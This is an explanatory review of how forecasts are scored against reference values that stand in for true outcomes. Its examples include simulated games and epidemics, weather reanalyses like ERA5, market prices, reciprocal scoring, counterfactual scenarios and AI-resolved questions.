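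ForecastBench-Sim selects its tail questions this way. Scoring only the cases in which a rare event happened would have been worse, because forecasters who exaggerate its probability would do best. But selecting by q complicates one of the main findings of Lee and colleagues, that every model overestimates rare events. In Micropolis, the models' average forecasts on tail questions were between 5% and 30%, while q averaged 1.5%.

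The base rate is roughly right on average across all the candidate questions, so it has no general tendency to overestimate. But on the FreeCiv tail questions, where q averages 2%, the base rate averages 17% and the models average 21%. Selecting the tail questions can therefore produce an overestimate of 15 percentage points in a forecast with no such bias, compared with 19 for the models. This makes the models' overestimate poor evidence by itself that they exaggerate small risks. Their forecasts may still be flawed, since they had a report on each game and a better reader might have identified more of the safe cases.

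Their other FreeCiv errors support the same conclusion. On mid-range questions, the models' forecasts averaged 31%, while the true average was 50%. On 50 questions with q of at least 95%, no model did better than a forecaster that always answered 50%. Models that barely distinguish likely events from unlikely ones will give forecasts that are too high for rare events and too low for common ones.

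A model's rank on each set then depends mostly on its general tendency to answer high or low. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 1st of 24 on the FreeCiv tail questions and 22nd on the mid-range ones, and GPT-5 Nano ranked 2nd and 23rd. Across all the models, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.70.

The Micropolis results provide better evidence that some of the overestimation is real. The average q across all 3,000 questions is about 18%. A forecaster who knew only this average and gave roughly that answer to every question would score 0.214 bits on the tail set. Four models did worse than this, even though they were given the reports.

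Lee and colleagues also gave eight models the same questions on five cities, varying the number of questions per prompt. Forecasts on tail questions were on average 15.1 percentage points too high with one question per prompt and 7.2 points too high with 50. The selection was identical in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. The sample answer in the instructions, 0.65, may be part of the cause. GPT-5 Mini gave exactly 0.65 in reply to 24.5% of the single-question prompts.

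More capable models overestimated less in Micropolis, which fits either explanation. They may be less biased, or they may be better at distinguishing worlds where an event has a 1% chance from worlds where it has a 9% chance, which would also reduce the effect of selection. A fairer test would group all 3,000 questions by the forecast instead of by q, and check whether events a model gave a 5% chance happened in 5% of replays.

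Selection also affects the mid-range questions in FreeCiv. The researchers drew equal numbers from five bands of q, although most candidates were near the ends of the range. Suppose the reports contain no information, the average q among all candidates is q̄, and the evaluator selects questions so that q is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A forecaster who correctly answers q̄ has an expected excess score of 1/12 + (q̄ − 1/2)², while an uninformed forecaster who always answers 50% scores 1/12, or 0.083. If q̄ is 20%, the well-informed forecaster scores 0.173, which is worse than the uninformed forecaster's score.

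This effect could have been the reason all 24 models lost to a constant 50% forecast on the FreeCiv mid-range set. Lee and colleagues checked by giving more weight to questions from the bands with more candidates. The constant forecast's score rose from 0.075 to 0.096, but it still beat every model. Reweighting within the set cannot correct for leaving out questions with probabilities below 5% or above 95%.

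### The Starsim repair

The first Starsim reference values came from the wrong set of simulated epidemics. Lee and colleagues ran each world 300 times and based the report on the run closest to the median. They then calculated the reference values by pooling all the runs whose total infections on day 20 were within 15% of that run's. In the slowest epidemic, the report showed 431 infections, so the 131 pooled runs could have had anywhere from 367 to 495. The researchers also didn't match the runs on how many people were still infectious, which affects how fast the disease spreads next.

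The researchers later saved the exact state of each reported epidemic at the end of day 20. They continued each one 1,000 times with no vaccine and 1,000 times each at 25%, 50% and 90% vaccine coverage, for a total of 16,000 new runs. They fixed the number of runs and the rules for the analysis before looking at any scores.

They then rescored the case-number forecasts they had already collected. They did not rescore 24 yes/no questions about which of two regions would have more infections. The answers to those questions still come from the pooled runs, and the researchers moved the questions to an appendix and left them out of the combined score. Their checks on how reasoning settings and repeated answers affect the Starsim results also use the old values.

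Another reason to set the yes/no questions aside was that two simple rules answered 16 of the 24. With no vaccine, the region that was ahead on day 20 always stayed ahead, and with 90% coverage in that region, it always fell behind. Including the yes/no questions would have raised the combined score's correlation with the capabilities index from 0.86 to 0.89.

The repair seems to have changed the overall results only slightly. The average scaled error on the vaccination questions rose from 0.65 with the old reference values to about 0.70 with the new ones. The forecasts were the same, so the rise does not mean the models got worse.

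The new values depend on details that a forecaster cannot learn from the report, such as the exact network of contacts in the saved epidemic and who is about to recover. The pooled runs varied some of these details, though crudely. To get a reference for someone who knows only the report, the researchers would need many epidemics that match all of it, but among their 300 runs of each world, only the reported run did.

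Smaller flaws of this kind are easy to miss. The original Micropolis engine reset its random numbers from the computer's clock whenever it loaded a city, so nobody could reproduce a replay until the researchers fixed the engine. In FreeCiv, the researchers replaced two replays because the civilization they used to observe the game had been eliminated. Each replacement made the reference depend slightly on the outcome, but could change an ordinary q by at most 0.1 percentage points.

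### Do the results carry over to real events?

Lee and colleagues compared their combined score with ForecastBench, FutureEval and Prophet Arena, three leaderboards for forecasts of real events. ForecastBench uses a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). According to Epoch AI, the group behind the capabilities index, some come from prediction markets and others from databases of, for example, economic statistics. The forecasting site Metaculus runs FutureEval, and Prophet Arena uses events from the prediction market Kalshi.

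Strong models tend to do well on every benchmark, so general capability could explain much of any agreement. The researchers therefore also computed partial correlations, which remove the part of each ranking that the capabilities index predicts.

| Leaderboard | Models in common | Correlation with ForecastBench-Sim | Correlation with the capabilities index | Partial correlation with ForecastBench-Sim (95% interval) |
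|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureEval | 18 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.59 (−0.04 to 0.88) |
| Prophet Arena | 9 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.67 (−0.47 to 1.00) |
| ForecastBench | 17 | 0.37 | 0.62 | −0.25 (−0.70 to 0.49) |

The capabilities index predicts the FutureEval ranking almost exactly as well as the simulated worlds do, which makes the high correlations less impressive. All three intervals for the partial correlations include zero, so the data do not establish that the simulated worlds measure any forecasting skill beyond general capability. The data do not rule it out either, particularly for Prophet Arena, where the comparison includes only nine models.

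The weak agreement with ForecastBench is harder to explain. Six of the eight most capable models had no ForecastBench score, which narrows the range of ability being compared. But the difference in models doesn't fully explain the gap, because on the 14 models that appear on both leaderboards, ForecastBench-Sim still had a correlation of 0.85 with FutureEval and 0.46 with ForecastBench.

ForecastBench-Sim partly measures knowledge of its games, which would not help a model forecast an election. Lee and colleagues tested the models on 206 true-or-false statements about Micropolis. Among models of similar capability, those that knew more about the game also made better mid-range forecasts, with a partial correlation of 0.59.

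The researchers also looked for a specific error in forecasts of both simulated and real events. Outcomes should exceed a calibrated forecaster's 75th percentile no more than 25% of the time. In FreeCiv, they exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 55.8% of the time for forecasts made 150 turns ahead. The researchers then gave 28 models historical counts of measles cases in US states, from seasons that began between 1928 and 1962. For forecasts made 20 weeks ahead, actual cases exceeded the 75th percentile 82.3% of the time, and the rate was above 25% for all 28 models.

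The measles figure probably exaggerates the error, because the researchers again selected data based on the true outcomes. They kept only fairly large outbreaks and used the complete record of each season to place the forecast before the peak. Measles cases were therefore about to rise, which a forecaster unaware of this selection could not have known, so even a calibrated forecaster would have predicted too low too often. The FreeCiv figure is less affected, since the researchers drew those questions nearly at random from the eligible ones.

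Most of the measles prompts showed only a series of numbers without identifying them as disease cases, but the missing label does not explain the error. On a smaller matched set, outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile 85.5% of the time without a label and 91.8% with one. Lee and colleagues had originally expected the lower quartiles to be too high, and they noticed this error when the expected one did not appear overall. A stronger test would use new outbreaks and choose the forecast dates without looking at what happened next.

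## Weather forecasts scored against model-made reconstructions

Unlike a simulated city, the atmosphere cannot be rerun, and instruments measure only parts of it. A global forecast gives a temperature for every point on a grid, including points far from any thermometer. To score the forecast at every point, evaluators use an *analysis*, an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment.

A forecasting centre makes an analysis by using its physics model to predict the current state from the state a few hours earlier, then adjusting that prediction towards the latest observations. More accurate sources get more weight. Suppose the model predicts 20 degrees with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer with a typical error of 2 degrees reads 23. Weighting each by the inverse of its squared error gives (20 × 1 + 23 × 0.25)/1.25 = 20.6 degrees. Real systems solve a much larger version of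 this problem every six hours, with millions of observations (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, *HealDA*, 2026). Where observations are scarce, the analysis is mostly the model's own prediction, including its errors.

Centres keep upgrading their models, so an analysis from 1985 is not comparable with one from 2022. A *reanalysis* solves this by repeating the procedure for past decades with one fixed version of the model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made ERA5 this way, using an older version of its physics model, the IFS. HRES-fc0, the other common reference, is the starting state of ECMWF's daily high-resolution forecast and comes from a newer version of the IFS.

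Nearly all AI weather models train at least partly on ERA5 because it covers several decades in fine detail, according to Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025) in *MAUSAM*. Evaluators also like it because it has a value for every grid point and hour. Using ERA5 for both purposes means that a model can share the errors of the data it is scored against. If ERA5 is 1 degree too warm in some valley every summer, an AI model trained on it will probably repeat the error and be scored as correct.

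HRES-fc0 can favour ECMWF's own forecasts in the same way, because the IFS produces both. It can also favour AI models, since developers often fine-tune them on HRES-fc0 after training them on ERA5.

### Two references for the same heat records

Wessel and colleagues tested how much the choice of reference affects forecast scores for record heat. They scored forecasts of 2022 land temperatures from two of Google's AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, and from the IFS ensemble, a set of 50 physics-based forecasts with slightly different starting states. All three systems started from ECMWF's operational analyses, and both AI models had been trained on HRES-fc0. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the highest ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell, month and hour.

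ERA5 has 622,799 record-heat cases for 2022 and HRES-fc0 has 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. These shared cases make up 51% of ERA5's records and 40% of HRES-fc0's. The overlap is larger for more ordinary heat. For temperatures above the 90th percentile, it is 65% of ERA5's cases and 75% of HRES-fc0's. For many of the unmatched records, the other dataset has a record in a nearby cell or on a similar day.

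Part of the disagreement comes from systematic temperature differences. The thresholds for both datasets come from ERA5's history, so wherever HRES-fc0 is usually warmer than ERA5, it can exceed the thresholds on days that were not exceptional. HRES-fc0 is warmer over parts of the Arctic and the northern mid-latitudes, and cooler over much of the tropics.

The datasets also differ over mountains, because the finer grid of HRES-fc0 can separate a hot valley from a cool ridge that ERA5 averages together. The main text of Wessel and colleagues' paper swaps the two grid spacings, giving 9 km for ERA5 and 31 km for HRES-fc0. Their appendix gives 31 km for ERA5 and 9 km for HRES-fc0, and *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* also gives about 9 km for the high-resolution model.

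When scored against HRES-fc0, the AI models clearly beat the IFS. For records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the IFS's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. When scored against ERA5, the AI models did about as well as the IFS overall. They had better Brier scores for records 84 hours ahead, when it was daytime over most land, but the IFS scored better at 72 hours, when it was mostly night.

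Most of the AI models' deficit when scored against ERA5 came from records that appear only in HRES-fc0. The AI models gave these cases much higher probabilities than the IFS did. A high probability here counts as a hit when scored against HRES-fc0 but as a false alarm when scored against ERA5.

Wessel and colleagues also scored 2020 forecasts from a version of GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, that was trained only on ERA5, and got the opposite result. This version clearly beat the IFS when scored against ERA5 but came last when scored against HRES-fc0. An AI model beat the IFS under each reference, but which model did so depended on its training data.

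Even a simple statistical correction can score better because it was fitted to the dataset used for scoring. Wessel and colleagues adjusted the IFS forecasts using a formula with six coefficients for each grid cell and lead time. When they fitted the coefficients to ERA5 and scored all temperature forecasts against ERA5, the adjusted IFS beat both AI models. When they fitted the same formula to HRES-fc0, the adjusted IFS did no better against ERA5 than the raw IFS. The physics forecasts were the same in both cases, so the whole difference came from the dataset used for fitting.

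### Checking against weather stations

Wessel and colleagues consider HRES-fc0 the more reliable of the two references because it uses a newer model, more observations and a finer grid. To settle the question, they used readings from 5,778 weather stations, comparing each station with the nearest land grid cell and with the station's own past records. The AI models again performed better than the IFS. WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS's Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen improved on it by 7% and 16%.

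The improvements at 72 hours are less than half as large as those against HRES-fc0. One possible reason is that models trained on HRES-fc0 score better against it. Another is that a station measures one spot, while a grid cell is up to 28 km across. This mismatch adds error to every system's score, which shrinks percentage differences. For example, if two systems have errors of 0.76 and 1.00, the first is 24% better. If the mismatch adds 1.4 to both, the gap is still 0.24, but the first is 10% better. The mismatch was clearly large, because 50% to 52% of station records were above all of the AI models' forecasts, compared with 9% to 21% of the records in HRES-fc0.

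The stations are only partly independent of the two datasets. Neither AI model trained directly on the station readings, but ECMWF used them to make both ERA5 and HRES-fc0. A badly placed thermometer that reads too high every afternoon can bias the analyses upward. The AI models can then learn this error and score better when evaluated against the same thermometer.

Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues reduced this overlap in a different comparison. They made six-hour forecasts from two analyses and scored them against observations from the following six hours, which neither analysis had used. This prevents the same reading from being used both to make a forecast and to score it, but a thermometer that is always too warm could still affect both the forecast and its score.

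Wessel and colleagues also tried a Brier score, derived in a later section, that corrects for errors in the reference. They treated one dataset as the truth, estimated how often the other mislabelled events, and adjusted the scores to match. The AI models scored better with either dataset as the truth. At the most extreme thresholds, the two datasets agree so little that the corrected scores are only a rough guide.

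The correction is weaker evidence for the AI models than it appears, and the station results support them better. If ERA5 is the truth, evaluators can score the forecasts against it directly, and those scores put the IFS ahead at the highest thresholds for three-day forecasts. The corrected scores probably differ because the method treats mislabelling as random among forecasts with similar probabilities. It sorts forecasts into ten equal probability bands, and since records are rare, nearly all forecasts are in the lowest band, from 0% to 10%. Within that band, the labelling errors are not random, because the AI models give higher probabilities to the records that only HRES-fc0 contains. The correction therefore cannot remove all the credit they get for this.

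In *Beyond the record*, which also covers 2022, AI models beat the IFS ensemble on heat records at almost every lead time when scored against ERA5. This seems to contradict the findings above, but three of the four AI models had trained only on ERA5, which gave them the advantage that WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 lacked. The study also used a grid about 170 km across at the equator, which averages away much of the mountain detail on which the two references disagree. For deeper heat records, the AI models mostly kept their lead when scored against HRES-fc0 instead.

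The same study re-examined 2020 forecasts from older AI models that give a single value instead of a range, and found that changing only the reference could reverse the models' rankings. Zhang and colleagues had used forecasts of this kind to argue that AI models cannot extrapolate to unprecedented weather.

By contrast, *Towards Fair Comparisons* reports broadly consistent results under ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses. However, its researchers scored versions of the AI models that started from ERA5 against ERA5, and versions that started from the operational analyses against those analyses. Because the reference always matched the starting data, the agreement does not show that the choice of reference is harmless.

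### Why a smoother reference lowers everyone's error

Forecasts look more accurate when scored against references with less fine detail. HealDA is an AI system from Nvidia and its partners that turns a day of observations into a global analysis in under a second. It was trained to imitate ERA5, but its maps of humidity and many other variables are smoother than ERA5's.

Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues scored three sets of forecasts against both ERA5 and HealDA's analyses: one from the IFS ensemble and two from the AI model FourCastNet 3, started once from ERA5 and once from HealDA. For humidity about 3 km above the ground, switching the reference from ERA5 to HealDA improved the scores of all three by the equivalent of 12 to 24 hours of lead time. The researchers estimate that a real gain of 24 hours takes about a decade of traditional model development.

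To see why, write the detailed map as S + D, where S is the broad pattern and D is the fine detail, which averages zero and has variance d². If a forecast f contains no information about the detail, its expected squared error is

- E(f − S)² + d² against the detailed map
- E(f − S)² against a smooth map that shows only S.

Scoring against the smooth map lowers the error by d², even though the forecast is unchanged. In the shared-error formula, the shared error is the detail that both the forecast and the smooth reference lack.

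Suppose the mean squared error against the smooth map, E(f − S)², is 1.0 for three-day forecasts and 1.5 for four-day forecasts, and d² is 0.5. Against the detailed map, the errors are then 1.5 and 2.0. The four-day forecast scored against the smooth map has the same error as the three-day forecast scored against the detailed map, so switching to the smooth map appears to improve the forecasts by a day.

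A smooth reference can also reverse the ranking of two forecasts, because the one that correctly predicts detail missing from the reference scores worse than the one that leaves that detail out.

The effect depends on the variable. Switching to HealDA's analyses hardly changed the scores for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 km up. This height varies mainly over large distances, so smoothing removes little from it. HealDA's maps of it in fact contain slightly too much fine-scale noise.

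### One reference for all, or one each

Evaluators usually score each system against the dataset it trained on or started from. They score models trained on ERA5 against ERA5, and the IFS against HRES-fc0. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues note that scoring a model against its own analysis is also the World Meteorological Organization's standard for physics-based models.

The convention keeps a systematic difference between two datasets from counting as forecast error. If ERA5 is half a degree warmer than HRES-fc0 over some region, a system that predicted HRES-fc0 perfectly would have a squared error of 0.25 there when scored against ERA5. Such effects can be considerable. For surface temperature one day ahead, the IFS ensemble has a CRPS of 0.41 degrees against ERA5 and 0.30 against its own analysis.

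But the scores are then no longer comparable, because the systems are predicting different things. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues give the extreme case of a system whose forecast and analysis are both the long-term average for the date, which gets a perfect score but contains no information about the weather. In their tests, they compared forecasts that started from HealDA with forecasts that started from ERA5. When they scored both against ERA5, the HealDA forecasts were worse for most variables. When they scored each against its own starting dataset, the HealDA forecasts appeared up to about 20% better for temperature and humidity at some high altitudes.

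This makes some published comparisons hard to interpret. Huracan, another AI system that works from raw observations, scores 0.23 degrees for surface temperature one day ahead when measured against its own analysis, while the IFS scores 0.30 against its own. Huracan's developers did not publish scores against ERA5, so it is unclear how much of Huracan's lead comes from an easier target. The two scores also come from different years.

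Weather services have the same problem with physics-based models. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) scores how well forecasts reproduce the physical structure of extreme weather. When analyses from the American GFS model replaced ERA5 as the reference, GFS forecasts gained 2.8 points for heat and 8.6 for tropical cyclones. The set of cases that can be scored also differs slightly between the two references, so some of the gain may not come from a closer match between forecast and reference.

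McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *WP-MIP*, call scoring a centre's forecasts against its own analysis "incestuous". Their project compares AI, physics-based and hybrid forecasts from 11 institutions and supplies analyses from five centres so that evaluators can score every forecast against each of them. It also includes two sets of forecasts, one in which each model starts from its own centre's analysis and one in which all models start from ECMWF's. Comparing them shows how much of a model's score comes from its starting data.

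The data used to start a forecast can affect its score because they may include observations made after the forecast's start time, which a centre forecasting in real time could not have used. ERA5 uses observations from up to nine hours later for its maps at 00:00 and 12:00 UTC, but only up to three hours later for those at 06:00 and 18:00. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues found that this gave forecasts starting at 00:00 or 12:00 an advantage of three to six hours of lead time.

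A single common reference makes scores comparable, but it favours systems that trained on it. It is better to score every system against each of several references. If one system wins under all of them, its training data probably did not decide the result. If the winner changes, as it did for record heat, the ranking depends on the reference. This method would still miss errors that all the references share. ERA5 and HRES-fc0 are made from many of the same observations, using versions of the same model, so they probably differ from each other less than either differs from the truth.

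### Reanalysis or instruments

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models that simulate the climate from 1979 to 2024, given historical sea surface temperatures. The rules required the models to train only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, and the researchers also scored all of them against ERA5. This is a reasonable way to compare the AI models with each other, because they all had the chance to learn the same errors from ERA5. Scores for 2015 to 2024 show whether a model merely memorised its training data, but not whether it learned those errors, which may well continue after 2014.

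The comparison with physics-based models is less fair. Most of the AI models had smaller average errors than GFDL-CM4, a conventional climate model, but GFDL-CM4 was not tuned to ERA5. Its simulation also ended in 2014, so the comparison covers only years in the AI models' training data. Henn and colleagues acknowledge the problem for rainfall. GFDL-CM4 does not fully reproduce the increase in rain that ERA5 shows in a band over the central tropical Pacific. That may not be a fault in GFDL-CM4, because ERA5's rainfall trends do not fully match observational datasets.

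No reanalysis could exist for one of the project's tests, which covered a hypothetical climate with the sea surface 2 or 4 degrees warmer everywhere. The researchers instead judged the AI models' results against the predictions of physics-based models. Three of the eight AI models predicted that the land would cool, which Henn and colleagues consider implausible.

*MAUSAM*, by contrast, relies mainly on instruments. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri scored seven AI models over India against 458 weather stations, rain gauges and satellite images, as well as against ERA5. Errors in temperature and wind were 15% to 45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. Six of the models generally had their smallest errors against ERA5. The seventh, Aurora, was trained on a mixture of datasets and had its smallest errors against the output of ECMWF's high-resolution model.

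The researchers conclude that tests against reanalyses can overstate skill. However, some of the 15% to 45% gap comes from comparing a single spot with a grid cell about 25 km across and would remain even if ERA5 were perfect, so the gap does not measure the overstatement. A change in the ranking of the models would be stronger evidence of shared error than a rise in all their errors.

The AI models' rainfall distribution was close to ERA5's, but the gauges recorded less light rain and more moderate and heavy rain in 2024. An evaluator who used only ERA5 would have missed most of this difference, which matters for flood warnings.

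Instruments make systematic errors too. The AI models predicted slightly more total rain than the gauges recorded, and Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri think the gauges are the most likely cause. Strong winds and splashing can make a gauge record too little rain, and gauges are too sparse to capture every local downpour. A model that learned to match the gauges exactly would forecast too little rain.

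## Forecasts scored against other forecasts or estimated outcomes

Many forecasting questions take years to resolve, and questions about the effects of a policy that nobody adopted never do. Evaluators can still score the answers against someone else's forecast or an estimate of the outcome.

### Market prices as targets

Some of the prediction-market questions in an early ForecastBench set don't resolve until 31 December 2050, according to *AIA Forecaster* (2025). In the original design, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on unresolved questions by their squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast, arguing that crowd forecasts move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. When a question resolved, they used the ordinary Brier score instead.

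Suppose the market gives an event a 30% chance and a forecaster correctly gives it 50%. While the market stays at 30%, her squared error against the market price is 0.2² = 0.04, and anyone who copies the price gets a perfect 0. Once the question resolves, her expected Brier score is 0.25 and the copier's is 0.29. For a market price m and a true probability q, her score is worse than the copier's by (q − m)² before resolution and better by the same amount, on average, after it.

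If the market price later rises to her forecast of 50%, her penalty falls to 0, while the person who copied the old price gets a penalty of 0.04. If the price rises only to 40%, they tie. Scoring against later prices therefore rewards people who predict price changes, but penalises people who have information that the price does not yet reflect. On a question that resolves in 2050, that penalty could last for decades.

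The leaderboard seems to have stopped counting unresolved questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 market forecasts, reproduces the superforecasters' published market score using only the 57 of their questions that have resolved. The leaderboard now uses the market price to measure difficulty, subtracting the market's Brier score from each forecaster's. For a forecast f, the expected result is (f − q)² − (m − q)². In the example above, the better-informed forecaster gets −0.04 and the copier gets 0, so knowing more than the market now improves a forecaster's score.

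Models can still score well by copying market prices, because the prices are accurate. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future* that GPT-4.5, then the best model on market questions, had largely repeated the prices in its prompts. Its forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994, and it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus compared ForecastBench's own test models with and without the price, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 points. The models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged.

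Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. This test is slightly harsh because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, while the price in the prompts was ten days older. No entry did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The two that came closest were a system from the company Cassi AI, with an adjusted score of −0.022, and the superforecasters, with −0.017.

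Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that Cassi's system had become the first AI system to move ahead of the superforecasters on market questions. The superforecasters had answered a different set of questions in 2024, so the comparison assumes that the market was about equally hard to beat on both sets.

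The market also affects the published scores because the scale adds back the market's average Brier score across all questions. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and their margin over the market stayed the same. Dominus calculates that the market's average Brier score had risen by 37%.

### Predicting another group's median

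If a government never adopts a policy, a prediction market cannot settle how many lives the policy would have saved. For such questions, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two independent teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and earns a larger prize the smaller the squared distance between the two. Since forecasters cannot see the other team's answers, their best strategy should be to work out what a careful forecaster would conclude.

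The prize alone does not guarantee careful work. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win only if all three answers match. They can say 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers is stable if all three give it, because anyone who changed their answer would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group always does the modelling, and expect it to lead everyone to the same number, only 500 million is stable. The method therefore relies on careful people reaching the same answer, which they often don't on the questions that most need it.

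Reciprocal scoring can also discourage forecasters from using private information. Someone who has read an obscure foreign article has a reason to ignore it if the other team has not seen it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams miss very little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But a single reader moves the team's median only by persuading teammates, so their argument also depends on open discussion within the team.

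In a randomised experiment on questions with known answers, forecasters judged by reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those judged by a proper scoring rule. Both groups beat a control group that was not held accountable for accuracy. The researchers then asked superforecasters to predict each other's estimates of how 13 US policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, and used the results to rank the policies.

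If both teams make the same mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards it. Suppose both medians are 5% and the true probability is 1%. A forecaster who says 5% gets a perfect score, and one who says 1% is penalised 0.04² = 0.0016. Recruiting more people with the same misconception would not help. The experiment shows that this was not a serious problem on questions researchers could check, but it provides little evidence about questions on which everyone relies on the same few published estimates.

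Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran a 2022 tournament on existential risks that had many such questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, it paid participants for correctly guessing what others would guess. It also paid for persuasive arguments and for forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic. A participant could earn the guessing prize by predicting the other group's median exactly while believing that median was wrong by a factor of ten.

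It is also unclear whether the experts' or the superforecasters' median would make the better target. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to views on long-run risk, so even a difference in accuracy on those questions would have done little to show which median is better.

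### Scoring forecasts against themselves

An evaluator who knows the outcomes but has no true probabilities or other outside standard can check whether a forecaster's score is close to what she should have expected. If she gives an event an 80% chance and believes it, she expects a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. In general, the expected score for a forecast of p is p(1 − p). Metaculus Journal's *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* proposes comparing this expected score with her actual score.

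A simulation can estimate how far luck could move a calibrated forecaster's score from its expected value. Suppose a forecaster makes 100 forecasts of 80% on unrelated questions. The evaluator draws an outcome for each one, with an 80% chance of yes, calculates the average Brier score, and repeats this 10,000 times. About 95% of the simulated averages fall between 0.11 and 0.21. If only 60 of the events happen, the forecaster's actual score is 0.28, which is strong evidence of overconfidence. But if many of the questions depend on the same election, independent draws make the range too narrow, and a calibrated forecaster could fail the test because of one surprising result.

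When the true probability is q, the actual score exceeds the self-expected score by an average of

(p − q)(2p − 1).

The average gap between the actual and expected scores is zero if the forecast is right, but also if p is 50%. Someone who always says 50% expects a score of 0.25 and gets it, even if every event happens. The check can therefore miss severe miscalibration near 50%. It can also miss overconfidence on some questions if underconfidence on others cancels it out.

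The check also cannot detect a lack of knowledge. Suppose 30% of a set of events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 30% chance expects a score of 0.21 and gets it. A second forecaster, who correctly sorts the events into those with a 90% chance and those with a 10% chance, expects a score of 0.09 and gets it. Both pass the check, although the second forecaster knows much more.

Simulating outcomes from someone else's forecasts makes it possible to judge forecasters' knowledge, but brings back reference error. Matter of Stats' *Squiggle Performances Revisited* simulated the 2024 Australian football season 10,000 times to separate forecasters' skill from their luck. It based the simulated margins on bookmakers' expectations, plus extra random variation to allow for bookmakers' errors. Replacing the bookmakers with an average of the previous season's ten best forecasters gave broadly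 similar results. This is mildly reassuring, though bookmakers and good forecasters probably share some mistakes.

### Projections for scenarios that did not happen

Suppose a model projects 1,000 hospital admissions if half the population is vaccinated. Only 40% of people get the vaccine, and there are 1,000 admissions. The projection matches the outcome, but if half the population had been vaccinated, there would have been only 800 admissions. The projection was 200 too high, and the lower vaccination rate happened to add 200 admissions.

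In *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, Howerton and Lessler (2025) call the model's own error *miscalibration* and the effect of the different vaccination rate *scenario deviation*. They argue that miscalibration matters more, because decision-makers rely on what a model projects for the scenarios they are considering. Measuring miscalibration requires the missing figure of 800, which replays can supply only for a simulated epidemic.

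Howerton and Lessler compare three ways round the problem:

- **Use only plausible scenarios.** The evaluator compares projections with reality only where the assumed vaccination rate was close to the actual one. Someone must decide what counts as close, and the remaining difference still gets blamed on the model.
- **Infer the errors.** Modellers rerun each model with the actual vaccination rate in each place and compare the result with what happened. The evaluator then fits a curve showing how the error varies with vaccination, and reads off the error at the rates in the original scenarios. This works only if the modellers do not use hindsight to improve their models before rerunning them.
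- **Estimate the missing outcomes.** The evaluator uses places with different vaccination rates to estimate how many infections each scenario would have produced, and compares the projections with those estimates.

They tested all three on simulated epidemics in 50 locations, where 30% to 50% of people were vaccinated. The models used slightly wrong transmission rates and projected the total number of infections at exactly 30% and 50% vaccination. Because Howerton and Lessler had written the true equations, they could calculate what would have happened in each scenario.

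Using only the closest scenario gave systematically biased results. The other two methods, inferring the errors and estimating the missing outcomes, estimated a model's average error about equally well. Inferring the errors gave a distribution not significantly different from the true one in 14 of 20 comparisons, and estimating the missing outcomes did so in 10.

Estimating the outcomes introduced its own bias. At 30% vaccination, the fitted curve overestimated infections in places where the disease spread fastest, which shifted the estimated errors of all the models by the same amount. The differences between their average errors were still correct, but a shift like this can change which model looks most accurate. Suppose a scenario would have produced 1,000 infections and the evaluator estimates 1,050. A model that projected 1,060 is 60 too high but appears only 10 too high, while one that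 projected 960 is 40 too low but appears 90 too low. The less accurate model looks better because its error is in the same direction as the evaluator's.

Howerton and Lessler prefer estimating the outcomes in most cases, and recommend using both of the better methods where possible. Their simulation favored estimation, which worked well only when they supplied each location's true transmission rate. Nobody would know that rate in practice. They also set vaccination rates at random, whereas real communities may vaccinate more people because an outbreak is bad. Karger and colleagues describe the same difficulty with mask mandates. A forecaster who thinks mandates save lives could still expect more deaths in a world with a mandate, because governments adopt them when many people are dying.

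### Questions resolved by machine

Some outcomes are public but take work to look up. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about late 2025 and to find the answers in January 2026. Three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer, and one running on Claude Opus 4.5 stepped in when they disagreed. An expert needed 13 minutes per question for the same job, so the whole set would have taken about 325 hours.

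The expert checked 100 questions chosen at random and found four errors. The system had resolved one question as yes when it should have been no, and one as no when it should have been yes. It had also answered two questions that it should have annulled because the required data were unavailable. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

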